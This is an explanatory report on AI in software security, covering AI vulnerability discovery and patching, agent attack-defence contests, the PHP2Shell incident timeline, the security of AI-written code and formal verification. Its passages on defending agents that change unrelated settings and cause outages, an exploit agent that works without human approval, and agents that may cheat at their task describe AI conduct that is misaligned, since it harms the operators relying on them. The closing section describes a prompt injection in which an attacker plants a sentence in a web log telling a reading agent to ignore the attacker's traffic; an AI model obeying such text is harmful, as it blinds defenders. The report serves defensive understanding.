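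Claude Code's share of the experiment cost about $120 in AI fees, while a person spent a week checking its patches. If that is even roughly typical, human review will be by far the most expensive part of fixing flaws with AI, and companies will be tempted to skip it.

The competitors used models that are now well out of date, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. A separate survey from November, also titled *SoK* (2026), reports that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed between 81% and 84% of the real vulnerabilities in one benchmark, while DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, fixed 80%. Defenders who can't get the restricted models therefore seem to be at much less of a disadvantage when writing patches than when searching for flaws. Kernel maintainers have also merged fixes from PortGPT, an open-source agent that can also use open-weight models.

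AI can also do some of the checking. In another benchmark the November survey covers, an AI judge's verdict on a patch matched that of a careful human reading 85% of the time, so a company that relied on the judge alone would get a different verdict on about one patch in seven.

### Defending while under attack

In the AI Cyber Challenge, the systems repaired software that nobody was attacking at the time. *Cybersecurity AI* describes 23 contests in which two teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each had 15 minutes to protect its own machine while breaking into the other team's. Each team had one agent for attack and one for defense, all running on Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent started with full administrator access to its team's machine, while the attacking agent started with only the other machine's network address.

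With two teams in each contest, there were 46 results.

| What counts as success | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gets into the other machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patches at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patches a flaw and keeps all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender does both, and no attacker gets in | 7 | 15.2% |

The 54.3% figure is the share of teams that patched at least one vulnerability, so a team that patched one and missed three still counted as a success. A patch counted even if the attacker had already broken in.

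Defenders lost most of their lead through outages. Of the 25 teams that patched something, 14 failed to keep their services fully available. Defending agents frequently changed settings that weren't vulnerable, such as those for remote login. On one machine that appeared in two contests, all four defending agents patched a flaw and no attacker got in, but none earned more than half the points for keeping services running. Real companies care a great deal about outages, because a shop that is offline loses sales whether a criminal or its own security agent took it down.

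Another four teams kept their services running but let an attacker in, either before the patch was in place or through another flaw.

The contests' 46 results are too few to show that AI attackers and defenders are equally good. The true difference in success rates between breaking in and patching without an outage could plausibly be anywhere from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favor to 22 in the attackers'. People also sometimes had to redirect the agents.

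Defenders have done better in later tests. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that attacking agents on simulated networks succeeded 41% to 100% of the time with no defender, and 0% to 55% of the time against defending agents. In a military scenario, a defender using Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. On a company network, the same model only limited the damage, cutting the number of compromised machines by 45% and tripling the time the attacker needed.

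A smaller model running on the defender's own computers did about as well, and on the company network it detected the attacker ten times faster. The quality of the monitoring mattered most. Whenever attackers moved from one machine to another, they used login details, as real attackers have long done.

*BlueSTAR* (2026) addresses self-inflicted outages by counting any damage a defender causes against its score. Its system, tested on live networks that included industrial equipment, uses fixed rules to respond quickly to obvious signs of an attack. A language model handles attacks that can be detected only by comparing evidence from several machines. The model contained attacks that the rules alone couldn't, and the rules still worked as well as before. But raw security logs were too large and noisy for the model to use, so other software had to extract the signs of an attack first. A company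 that keeps poor logs would get much less out of such an agent, however good the model is.

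## Is the world's software being repaired before attackers exploit it?

A company's agents can repair code its own engineers wrote, but most of the software a company runs comes from elsewhere. A hospital doesn't write its operating system, its web browser or the programming language behind its website. When one of those has a flaw, the hospital must wait for someone else to fix it before it can install the fix.

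So far AI has sped up fixing flaws much more than installing the fixes. Firefox's developers have fixed dozens of serious flaws that AI found, and Linux's developers now fix about four times as many flaws per release as they used to. But organizations typically take more than a month to install patches, and some devices never get them, while attackers often start exploiting flaws within a day. An example came in October, with two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. Four weeks after the patch came out, more than half of the exposed servers still didn't have it.

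### How a patch helps attackers

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the software's maker has released a patch and the people who run the software have installed it. They also have to check that the patch took effect, which is easy to get wrong. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* tells administrators to restart PHP after updating it and confirm that the new version is answering visitors' requests.

Releasing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, because they can compare the old version with the new one and see what changed. If the new version checks the length of a message before copying it, the old version presumably didn't, so an attacker can try sending a message that is too long. Anyone who hasn't installed the patch is therefore in more danger than before its release.

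Attackers can start probing for a flaw within a day of its patch. WordPress, a popular system for building websites, patched a security flaw on July 17, 2026. ELLIO's *wp2shell in the Wild* reports that the first probe for it reached the company's network of decoy servers at 08:12 UTC the next morning, and that mass exploitation followed within 48 hours of the patch. The exploit_agent system that Google found in November does this work without human approval.

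### What AI has found

OpenAI's October search of the Linux kernel, which runs Android phones and much of the cloud, found one of the year's largest batches of flaws. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's agents built a working exploit and wrote a proposed patch for each of 948 distinct flaws. Some press accounts describe the 948 as exploits and others as patches, and both are correct.

Agents first picked out the 7% of the kernel's code that matters for security and that a user with few privileges can reach. Others read that code and listed 2,308 suspected flaws within 12 hours. The agents reproduced about three-quarters of these, then turned the most promising into 1,169 working exploits. OpenAI grouped the exploits that used the same flaw, which left 948 distinct flaws. The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per distinct flaw.

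Each exploit gives full control of a machine to somebody who already has a limited account on it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026), these flaws don't let a stranger in from the internet by themselves. An attacker would first need a stolen password or another flaw, so the exploits are most useful as the second step in an exploit chain. OpenAI advises assuming that a well-funded attacker who gets any account on an out-of-date system can take over the whole machine.

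Hacking contests have paid between $20,000 and $70,000 for a single exploit of this kind, and AI is quickly making such exploits cheaper. In July, OpenAI ran the same sort of search with GPT-5.6 Sol and got 166 exploits for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The October model found more than five times as many, even though Linux's developers had spent the intervening three months fixing flaws. Defenders therefore seem unlikely to fix all the flaws attackers could use any time soon, since the July search had evidently found only a small part of what was there, and a stronger model may well show the same about the October search.

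According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown, so other people had already found the remaining 38%. This overlap is somewhat encouraging because it fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's suggestion that AI tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would favor defenders. But attackers may have secretly found some of the 588 already, and the figures can't show how many.

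Firefox's developers have had a similar experience. Anthropic's Mythos found 271 flaws in the browser, and GPT-6 Cyber then found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated high severity. The two numbers aren't comparable, because the 81 leaves out minor flaws. Firefox was already among the most heavily checked programs in the world. A Mozilla engineer quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) says the 81 flaws had survived hardening "with multiple generations of frontier models".

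### How much of it has been fixed

The Linux search and the human review of its results took ten days. By the end, 61 of the 948 flaws had been fixed in the main version of Linux, another 43 had patches waiting, and developers were publicly discussing 299 more. The other 545, or 57%, showed no visible progress. Infobae reports that the Linux developers had made this progress on their own, and that OpenAI's patches were only proposals for them to consider. So The Vanguard USA was wrong, at least about Linux, to report in early November that all the flaws had been patched.

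OpenAI has since sent the developers hundreds of reports with patches, starting with the most serious flaws. The patches make these reports much more useful than a bare list of flaws, but somebody still has to review each one. Clubic's *L'IA d'OpenAI découvre 948 failles dans Linux* reports that several of the agents' early patches could have slowed the kernel or missed other variants of the same flaw.

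Mozilla moved faster. It had fixed more than 60 of GPT-6 Cyber's findings by the time OpenAI announced the model, according to Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI meldet 948 Wege zu Root-Rechten unter Linux* (2026). Firefox also updates itself on most people's computers, so users get the fixes with little effort.

Six teams had registered to attack Firefox in Berlin at Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers win money for breaking into popular products. Two days before the contest, Mozilla patched a flaw that GPT-5.5 had found, and five of the six teams withdrew, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. The most likely explanation is that several teams were relying on that flaw. If so, one patch stopped several attacks, which is the kind of defense Brockman argues AI can provide.

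Smaller projects are further behind. OpenAI and Trail of Bits run Patch the Planet, a program that finds and fixes flaws in open-source software. Trail of Bits' public tally lists 2,036 reports across 70 projects. Developers have merged fixes for 466 of these, or 23%, and another 213 fixes are waiting for approval. The share of real flaws fixed must be higher than 23%, because the total includes reports that turned out not to need a fix.

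Some of the largest repair totals are the weakest evidence that software is safer. OpenAI's scanning tool, Codex Security, has 500,000 findings logged as fixed. But when OpenAI searched its own systems, fewer than one in five distinct findings could be reproduced, so a large share of the 500,000 may never have been usable by an attacker.

Big software makers are also releasing far more patches. Microsoft's July release fixed a record 622 flaws, according to IST's *Two Sandbox Escapes, One Coalition, and 622 Patches* (2026), and Oracle released roughly 1,450 patches in one month. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of flaws fixed in each Linux release has risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000.

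Some projects may be starting to catch up. On November 8 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that fixes were now coming in faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* calls this cautious optimism. The caution is warranted, because he wrote this days after OpenAI announced the 948 flaws, when hundreds of them were still open.

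Microsoft is gloomier and expects known but unpatched flaws to pile up for several years, because flaws are fixed more slowly than they are found. Torvalds and Microsoft could both be right. Torvalds was writing about fixes reaching the main version of Linux, but a hospital's server gets a fix only after its Linux supplier has packaged it and the hospital's staff have installed it.

### Three statistics about speed

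People who argue that defenders are losing tend to cite some combination of these figures.

| Figure | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| −7 days (Google's Mandiant) | 2025 | Mean time from a patch's release to the first exploitation of the flaw |
| Well below 24 hours (Microsoft) | July 2025 to June 2026 | Median time from a flaw's discovery "in the wild" to a working attack |
| 43 days (Verizon) | 2025 | Median time organizations took to finish installing patches |

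Kutscher (2026), in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, estimates that attackers exploited flaws an average of seven days before a patch existed (−7 days). The average was 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Some later accounts omit the minus sign and wrongly report that attackers now take "under seven days", a much milder finding.

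Even so, an average time to exploitation of −7 days doesn't mean that attackers usually exploit a flaw before its patch comes out. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after their patches come out, and a spy agency starts using a tenth flaw 160 days before its patch comes out. The average for the ten flaws is −7 days, although defenders had time to patch nine of them. The figure also covers only exploited flaws, since a flaw that attackers ignore has no time to exploitation. Quick patching would have protected a company from an unknown share of these attacks, but not from those that came before the patch.

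AI probably had little to do with the fall in Mandiant's figure. Most of the fall happened before 2025, and Kutscher writes that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". Attackers were already exploiting flaws before they were patched, without help from models like Mythos.

Microsoft starts counting at a different point, when a flaw is discovered in the wild, which may be before or after the patch. It stops counting when somebody has a working attack, which may be well before that attack hits anyone. Help Net Security reports Microsoft's figure as a median, so a few extreme cases can't pull it down the way they can with Mandiant's.

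Verizon's figure for the median time companies take to patch their software rose from 32 days to 43, according to The Costa Rica News. Companies may not have become lazier, since a team that installs the same number of patches each week will fall behind if the number of patches doubles. Either way, attackers have more time to exploit the unpatched software.

The 50-day difference between −7 and 43 doesn't measure how long companies are exposed, because one number is a mean and the other a median, and they cover different flaws. Also, a company that takes 43 days to patch a flaw nobody attacks has lost nothing. A proper comparison would follow the same flaws in the same companies and count how often attackers exploited a flaw before the company patched it. No published figure comes from such a comparison, but individual cases come closer, and the best-documented one from 2026 is PHP2Shell.

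### PHP2Shell

PHP2Shell is researchers' name for two flaws in PHP that can let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. According to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*, a PHP developer noticed signs of one of the flaws in 2024, long before it was patched, while working through the results of a security audit. Nobody could show how to attack it, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking older websites or add-ons. The developers couldn't agree on a fix, so the work stalled.

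On August 11, 2026, the security company Calif reported a way to take over a server through that flaw. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. Calif had used an AI model, but a person decided where to look. Researchers at the security company Wiz said the attack needed a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve", and that frontier models had made it much easier.

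The PHP problem is a very good example of what Brockman means by tech debt. The developers knew about it, had sensible reasons to put off fixing it, and suffered no consequences until AI made the attack practical.

The rest of the story moved faster, and times are in UTC.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 17 | Amazon's decoy servers record an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| October 20 | The flaws' official ID numbers leak, and Calif accidentally publishes a video of a working attack |
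| October 21, 07:41 | The security company Chainguard releases patched software more than six hours too early |
| October 21, about 08:30 | ELLIO sees the first scanning for vulnerable servers |
| October 21, 14:00 | PHP releases the patches, a day ahead of schedule |
| October 22 | Cloudflare has counted millions of attempted attacks |
| October 23 | 34.4 million PHP installations are still vulnerable |
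| October 30 | Attacks begin on security equipment made by Check Point |
| November 19 | More than half of the 50 million exposed servers are still unpatched |

The most worrying event is the attempt on October 17. It came 67 days after the August reports and four days before the patch, when only the finders, PHP's developers and the companies preparing updates should have known the details. Amazon hasn't worked out how the attacker got the information, according to TechRadar's *No, the internet isn't dying* (2026). Somebody may have leaked it, but two teams had already found the same cause independently, so an attacker could have found it too. As AI makes such independent discoveries more common, taking ten weeks to release a patch becomes riskier.

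Chainguard's mistake shows how little attackers need. Companies that package PHP had received the patches early, on the understanding that they would all release them at the same time. Once Chainguard's version was public, anyone could compare it with the old one. *PHP2Shell* (2026), a guide from Pentest-Tools.com, reports that the scanning ELLIO saw started about 50 minutes later. The timing could be a coincidence, because copies of Calif's video were already circulating.

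Administrators seem to have patched quickly at first and then slowed down. Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* gives the October 23 figure from Censys, a company that scans the internet, and Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) gives Censys's figure for November 19. If Censys counted the same way each time, roughly a third of the 50 million servers were safe within two days, and fewer than ten million more became safe over the next four weeks. The true numbers could be somewhat higher or lower, because a server's version number doesn't always show whether it has the fix.

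So far the damage looks small next to the number of vulnerable servers. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins among millions of attempts. To break in, an attacker needs to know how the target's copy of PHP arranges its memory, and a wrong guess usually crashes the process.

But some attackers have got past that obstacle. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* describes an attack on a decoy server in which the intruders first made PHP leak part of its memory, then used the leaked data to run a command. Cybernews reports that suspected Chinese hackers used PHP2Shell to breach a network affiliated with the US government. Attackers have also compromised dozens of firewalls, and some of those who targeted Check Point's equipment brought destructive tools.

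Millions who patched slowly were therefore lucky that this flaw was hard to exploit. They would have fared much worse with flaws like August's in PaperCut, where an attacker needed less than four hours to make the first intrusion.

On November 19, PHP's developers patched 18 more flaws, seven of them critical, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Several were in the same parts of PHP as the October flaws, including the code that handles users' sessions. They are harder to exploit because they need unusual settings, but administrators who had rushed to install October's patch had to update again four weeks later.

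### Systems that can't be patched

Brockman's advice depends on companies being able to install a fix once they have one. The security specialist John Gallagher objects that operators can't stop many industrial systems to patch them. A power station can't shut down whenever the maker of its control software finds a flaw, and an update that makes a controller restart at the wrong moment could do more harm than an attacker.

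These systems do have worrying flaws. Dragos, an industrial security company, tested one of OpenAI's models on a mock power plant and gave it almost no information. The model found two zero-days in engineering software for the relays that protect electrical equipment. The flaws exposed the logic that decides when circuit breakers trip.

The open letter proposes protecting such systems in other ways, which security people call compensating controls. For instance, a plant might cut the vulnerable machine off from the office network and allow connections from only one closely watched computer.

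Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, blocked the known forms of the PHP2Shell attack for all its customers, including those who pay nothing. Many of the confirmed break-ins involved Palo Alto Networks firewalls whose control pages were open to the internet, so blocking internet access to those pages would have protected their owners without a patch. But PHP's *News Archive* (2026) warns that its own suggested stopgaps block only particular routes of attack and "do not make an installation safe".

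Compensating controls therefore work well for a power station whose engineers know which machines are vulnerable, but they don't help much with equipment that everyone has forgotten. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, 73% of PHP installations were running versions that no longer get regular updates. The PHP team wrote emergency fixes for a few of these versions, but not for the oldest. PHP is also built into devices whose owners may not know it's there. The forensics expert Hal Pomeranz expects many of these devices never to get a patch, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026).

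For machines that nobody updates, finding flaws faster is almost entirely harmful. Once a flaw that AI found is patched, attackers can use the patch to locate the flaw, and these machines remain vulnerable. An agent that searched a company's network for forgotten equipment would do more good here than one that searched for new flaws, which is a reason to take the inventory stage of OpenAI's Defense Factory seriously.

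### The people who have to fix it

Much of the world's software depends on very few people. PHP has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware. Between July and the October emergency, they published 15 numbered vulnerabilities and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. In October, Google suspended part of its program that pays people for finding flaws in open-source software, because invalid automated reports had overwhelmed the program.

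Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data transfer tool that many programs use, objects that AI misjudges how severe flaws are. An inflated rating wastes a maintainer's time even when the flaw is real, because the maintainer drops other work to deal with it. Trail of Bits' tally contains what looks like an example. Four entries for Scapy, a network traffic analyzer, describe how traffic from PostgreSQL, a widely used database, makes Scapy stop recording. Three rate the problem as medium severity and one as high.

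The usual remedy for false reports is runtime validation, in which the agent has to reproduce a flaw before reporting it, as in OpenAI's Defense Factory. This removes most imaginary flaws but doesn't establish how serious the real ones are. A crash that is a nuisance on an analyst's laptop could be an emergency on a hospital's server, so people still need to check the severity ratings. OpenAI's researchers did this for the Linux flaws, and OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* lists severity correction among the program's regular steps.

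A working exploit helps more, because it shows what an attacker could do. It can also reveal that a flaw has been underestimated. GPT-6 Cyber found that 30 Firefox problems Mozilla already knew about were more severe than previously reported, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). PHP's developers underestimated their flaw for two years, and AI played no part in that mistake. So Stenberg's objection is a good reason to reject careless reports, but a weaker reason to reject AI reports that come with proof. In a review by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and its sister body CERT-EU, maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 issues they had assessed.

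Some defenders hope to have AI fix every flaw, so that nobody needs to rank them. Bob Lord, a specialist in making software secure by design, told the panel covered in IST's report that this idea "was silly a year ago" and that people now say they're doing it. Fixing everything could work for a company that can test patches against its own systems. But an open-source project also has to consider other people's systems, and many of its users will blame the project when an update breaks something.

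In 2024, PHP's developers had found the warning signs of a flaw and had several possible fixes, but each would have caused trouble for somebody. The team has since called the delay in fixing it an organizational failure and is changing its procedures so that hard cases reach its leaders sooner. AI could have helped by showing how dangerous the flaw was or by testing each fix against thousands of add-ons, but someone would still have had to choose whose software to break.

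## Can AI produce software with few flaws to begin with?

Preventing flaws is more valuable than repairing them faster, because a flaw that is never written needs no patch, and no hospital has to find time to install one. Repair is also falling behind. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of fixes for only 629.

Brockman's long-run hope depends on preventing flaws through "superhumanly secure code" and formal verification. He sets a more modest goal for OpenAI's own code, which is to eliminate "some classes of software vulnerabilities" from new code.

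AI agents still write a lot of insecure code, especially when nobody mentions security. But in 2026 they helped prove properties of real programs in weeks, when such proofs used to take experts years.

### How secure is AI-written code?

The results from 2025 were poor. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study by Wessling in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests, and newer and larger models did no better. It also cites Schreiber and Tippe, who examined 7,703 GitHub files credited to AI tools and found at least one flaw in 12.1% of them. That rate is presumably lower because many ordinary files don't do anything an attacker would care about.

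In October 2026, Wu, Ge and colleagues published a much harder test in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, based on 150 real vulnerabilities. They removed the code around each one and asked six AI agents to write it again from a description of what it should do, with no mention of security. Each vulnerability became three tasks: writing a function, a whole file, and a larger part of the project. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

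Five of the six agents wrote working code about 90% of the time. Claude Fable 5 did best on security, but only 25.1% of its answers both worked and withstood the attack. The others scored between 16.4% and 24.7%.

In one task, Kimi K3 had to rebuild a feature that imports files uploaded by users. It wrote 33 checks, and its code passed all 14 hidden tests of whether the feature worked but failed all four security tests. It had used a standard file reader in its default mode, in which an uploaded file can control which program components are created. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the same reader in its safe mode.

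Every task in the benchmark comes from a place where somebody had already made a mistake, so the original programmers would have scored zero. These scores therefore don't mean that three-quarters of AI-written code is insecure. An agent that scores 25% has avoided a quarter of the original mistakes, though it may have made others that the tests didn't cover. So the benchmark can't show whether AI writes more or less secure code than people do, which is what "superhumanly" is about. A fair test would have people and agents write the same programs from scratch, then have the same attackers try to break both.

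Wu and colleagues also tried adding one sentence that asked for secure code. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2% and GLM-5.3's from 21.3% to 38.2%, while DeepSeek V4-Pro's barely changed. This is encouraging for Brockman's argument because it suggests that some models can write more secure code than they do by default. Training could presumably make them do so without being asked.

But even with the reminder, the best score was below 50%. The agents almost never prevented flaws that involve an unwritten rule, such as which data a page may reveal or which addresses a server may contact. The old invoice page in the earlier example had this kind of flaw. Its code doesn't include the rule that customers shouldn't see each other's invoices, so an agent has to work that out from what the shop does.

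### How old flaws get into new code

Coding agents read and imitate a project's existing code, which is usually what their users want. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that code is insecure in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. They built 20 pairs of tasks from real projects written in C and C++. The tasks in each pair differed only in how secure similar code elsewhere in the project was.

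The share of secure answers was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when there was insecure code nearby. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 copied flaws too. The effect was only 3.4 points when agents wrote a new web application beside other applications that it didn't depend on. Telling agents to be careful helped but didn't solve the problem.

When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own insecure code, the agents spotted the flaw 69.9% of the time. A company could therefore catch many of these flaws by having an agent check its own work before submitting it. A different model might catch more. In Wu and colleagues' test, at least one of the six agents produced a secure answer for 44% of the tasks, while the best single agent did so for 25.1%.

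Sun and colleagues cite research showing that newer models write fewer vulnerabilities, unlike the older ones Wessling tested. But AI is also increasing the amount of code. About half of Google's new code came from AI by early 2026, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), and Sun and colleagues now put the share at 75%. The number of new flaws falls only if quality improves faster than volume grows. If a company's agents write three times as much code as its programmers used to, with half as many flaws per line, the company adds 50% more flaws than before.

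### How a proof rules out a flaw

Formal verification can show that a program has no flaws of a particular kind, however much code an agent writes. This small program adds up the *n* numbers in a list called *a*, whose positions run from 0 to *n* − 1.

```
total = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

A common mistake is to write `i <= n` in the third line. The program then reads one position past the end of the list, which may hold other data, such as part of a password. A test could miss the mistake if that position held a zero, because the total would still be right.

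The specification states what the program must do. Here it could require *i* to be at least 0 and less than *n* whenever the program reads `a[i]`. The proof is short. The counter *i* starts at 0 and only goes up, so it is never negative. The program checks that *i* is less than *n* just before each read. Every read is therefore inside the list, whatever the list's contents or length. With `i <= n` as the check, the proof fails because *i* could equal *n*.

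A proof checker is a program that confirms each step of a proof follows from the ones before it. The widely used systems Lean and Rocq both include one. The checker makes unreliable AI useful, because if a model submits 50 bad proofs and one good one, the checker will accept only the good one. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), says in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that proof provides a guarantee, rather than the confidence that comes from testing.

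But the guarantee covers only what is in the specification. A program that ignored the list and always answered 0 would satisfy this specification, since it never reads anything. Somebody has to remember to add the requirement that the answer be the sum of the numbers.

### Memory-safe languages

Some programming languages prevent this mistake without a proof. If a program in Python, Java, Go or Rust tries to read past the end of a list, it normally stops with an error. Most programs that would use a piece of memory after releasing it can't be built in Rust. C and C++ don't have these protections, and most of Linux and PHP is written in C.

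Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of all vulnerabilities to memory-safety flaws. Microsoft and Google have reported similar shares for their large C and C++ programs, but the figure must be too high for the many websites written in safer languages. PHP2Shell depended on how PHP arranges its memory, so a version of PHP written in a memory-safe language would probably have avoided it.

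For new software, choosing such a language is the easiest way to eliminate a whole class of flaws, and it doesn't require AI. But the flaws it removes are the ones AI agents already handle best. In Wu and colleagues' test, 34.3% of attempts at the memory-safety tasks produced working, secure code, compared with 0.7% for tasks where the danger was revealing data to the wrong people. Scores were especially low in Go and PHP, where programmers rarely have to worry about memory, because the tasks in those languages mostly involved other kinds of flaws.

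The languages' own tools can have bugs too. Anthropic's researchers found a previously unknown bug in the Rust compiler, the program that turns Rust code into machine code, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026).

### What AI has verified

The best-known verified program is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) explains that seL4's proof shows the C code follows its specification and doesn't crash. As of 2009, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C, and its proof was 200,000 lines long and had taken 20 person-years, according to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025). That is about half a day's work for every line of C, which explains why few companies tried verification.

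Kaashoek and Zeldovich at MIT have verified a kernel of similar size with help from AI agents. The kernel, xv6, has 6,657 lines and is used mainly for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) reports that the project took 102 days, including building the framework for the proofs. The agents helped write 1.6 million lines of proof, which the two researchers didn't have to inspect because Rocq checked them. If both researchers worked every day, they spent about a sixteenth as much human time per line of kernel code as the seL4 team. This comparison leaves out the cost of the AI, and the two proofs cover different things.

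They found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it. Whenever they changed the kernel, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours. That matters because real software changes constantly, and old proofs may not apply to a new version.

In November Google DeepMind verified far more widely used software, the core encryption code of the messaging app Signal. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that this took four weeks and more than six million lines of proof, and that experts reviewed every specification. As a check, the team put two old bugs back into the code, and the system proved that both versions were insecure. It found no new vulnerabilities in the current code. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that earlier verification work on Signal sped up the project and that DeepMind hasn't disclosed the cost.

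The only price available comes from Inc. Russia, which reports that an AI tool built by a university researcher and colleagues completed a verification project on Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500. Similar work had previously taken three specialists five months. The Signal project was probably much smaller than DeepMind's, which covered the machine code that computers run.

РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") reports that Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, used Claude to prove that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries wouldn't crash under stated conditions. Claude also found hundreds of bugs, including one that appears only when an image decoder receives about 64 MB of data. It wrote the specifications by converting the libraries' existing tests. This may be the most promising approach for old software, because many projects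 have tests but hardly any have a formal specification.

Brockman's claim that OpenAI's models are "incredible at mathematical proofs" has also held up. OpenAI needed 17 hours to check its 166-page Navier–Stokes proof in Lean. Cook (2026) estimates in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that the same job would have taken people about 130,000 hours.

### What a proof leaves out

Somebody has to decide what a program should do, whereas mathematicians mostly agree on what a theorem should say. DeepMind's researchers spent most of their effort on specifications. They concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*.

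Help Net Security reports that in Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs by trying to reason informally that the code was correct. It found all 21 when the researchers gave it the rule the code should obey, and eight when it had to work out the rule itself.

A valid proof can also be worthless. Late in the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that their theorem about surviving a power failure assumed the computer got a fresh disk every time it restarted. The proof was correct but didn't apply to a real power failure. An agent had noted the problem in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full.

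AI can write the specifications too. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that did so with almost no human help, proving more than 1,200 theorems about three real projects and finding bugs in a drone's autopilot. But Inc. Russia reports that June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who both worked on seL4, warn that automated specifications could give developers a false sense of security. If an agent misunderstands what a program is for, it can write the wrong specification and then prove that the program meets it.

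Every proof also depends on things it doesn't prove. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that DeepMind's proof relies on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the machine, and assumes that the lowest-level cryptography works. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes tested an AI-verified version of the compression library zlib with many unusual inputs and found a memory flaw in the software that runs Lean programs. Researchers can verify some of these lower layers too, and AI agents have already written most of a proof for a processor design, but such a proof can't rule out defects in the physical chip.

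Attackers can bypass a proof. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) used agents to prove that parts of another compression library, liblzma, handle memory safely. Proofs about the decoder wouldn't have stopped the backdoor that somebody slipped into the library in 2024 after spending years earning its maintainer's trust.

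The amount of old code is another obstacle. Linux has tens of millions of lines, thousands of times as many as xv6, and most of it has no formal specification. Even when somebody produces a verified replacement for an old program, companies have to adopt it, and forgotten devices will keep running the old one. For the next few years, verification seems most useful for small pieces of software that many others depend on, such as encryption libraries and the programs that isolate one customer's data from another's.

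### Could proofs have prevented the Hugging Face break-in?

Proofs could have prevented part of the incident, because the agents used unknown software flaws and a proof of the right property would have ruled out some of them. The software meant to isolate the agents would have been a good place to start. The xv6 proof shows that this is possible on a small scale, since it guarantees that no program running on xv6 can corrupt the kernel's memory. It doesn't rule out programs leaking information to one another, so OpenAI would have needed a further proof that its agents couldn't communicate.

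Verification would not stop attackers from using the leaked passwords and keys, because a login system that admits anyone with a valid password meets its specification even when the password is stolen. It could still limit the damage. Cook notes that people can use verification to check whether a set of security policies is consistent, and a company could similarly try to prove that no single account opens every system. But the proof would be based on the permissions in the company's records, so it would be wrong about any account that somebody had forgotten to list.

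## What can go wrong when AI agents do the defending?

An agent that protects a company has to read material that attackers may have written, such as log entries, code and bug reports. It also needs access to the systems it protects. Anyone who takes control of the agent gets that access, so the agent is itself a target. It can also make mistakes or cheat at its task even when nobody is attacking it.

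Brockman's precautions limit the damage from all three problems. But some of the precautions slow the defense, and companies use agents largely because people respond too slowly.

### Instructions hidden in the evidence

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI will read, so that the AI follows them. This works because a language model receives its legitimate instructions and the material as one stream of text and can't reliably distinguish between them.

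An AI agent might search a web server's log for signs of a break-in. The log records the address of every page that visitors request, even if the page doesn't exist. An attacker can request a made-up address containing a sentence that tells the agent to ignore the attacker's traffic. This puts the sentence in the log without the attacker having to break into anything.

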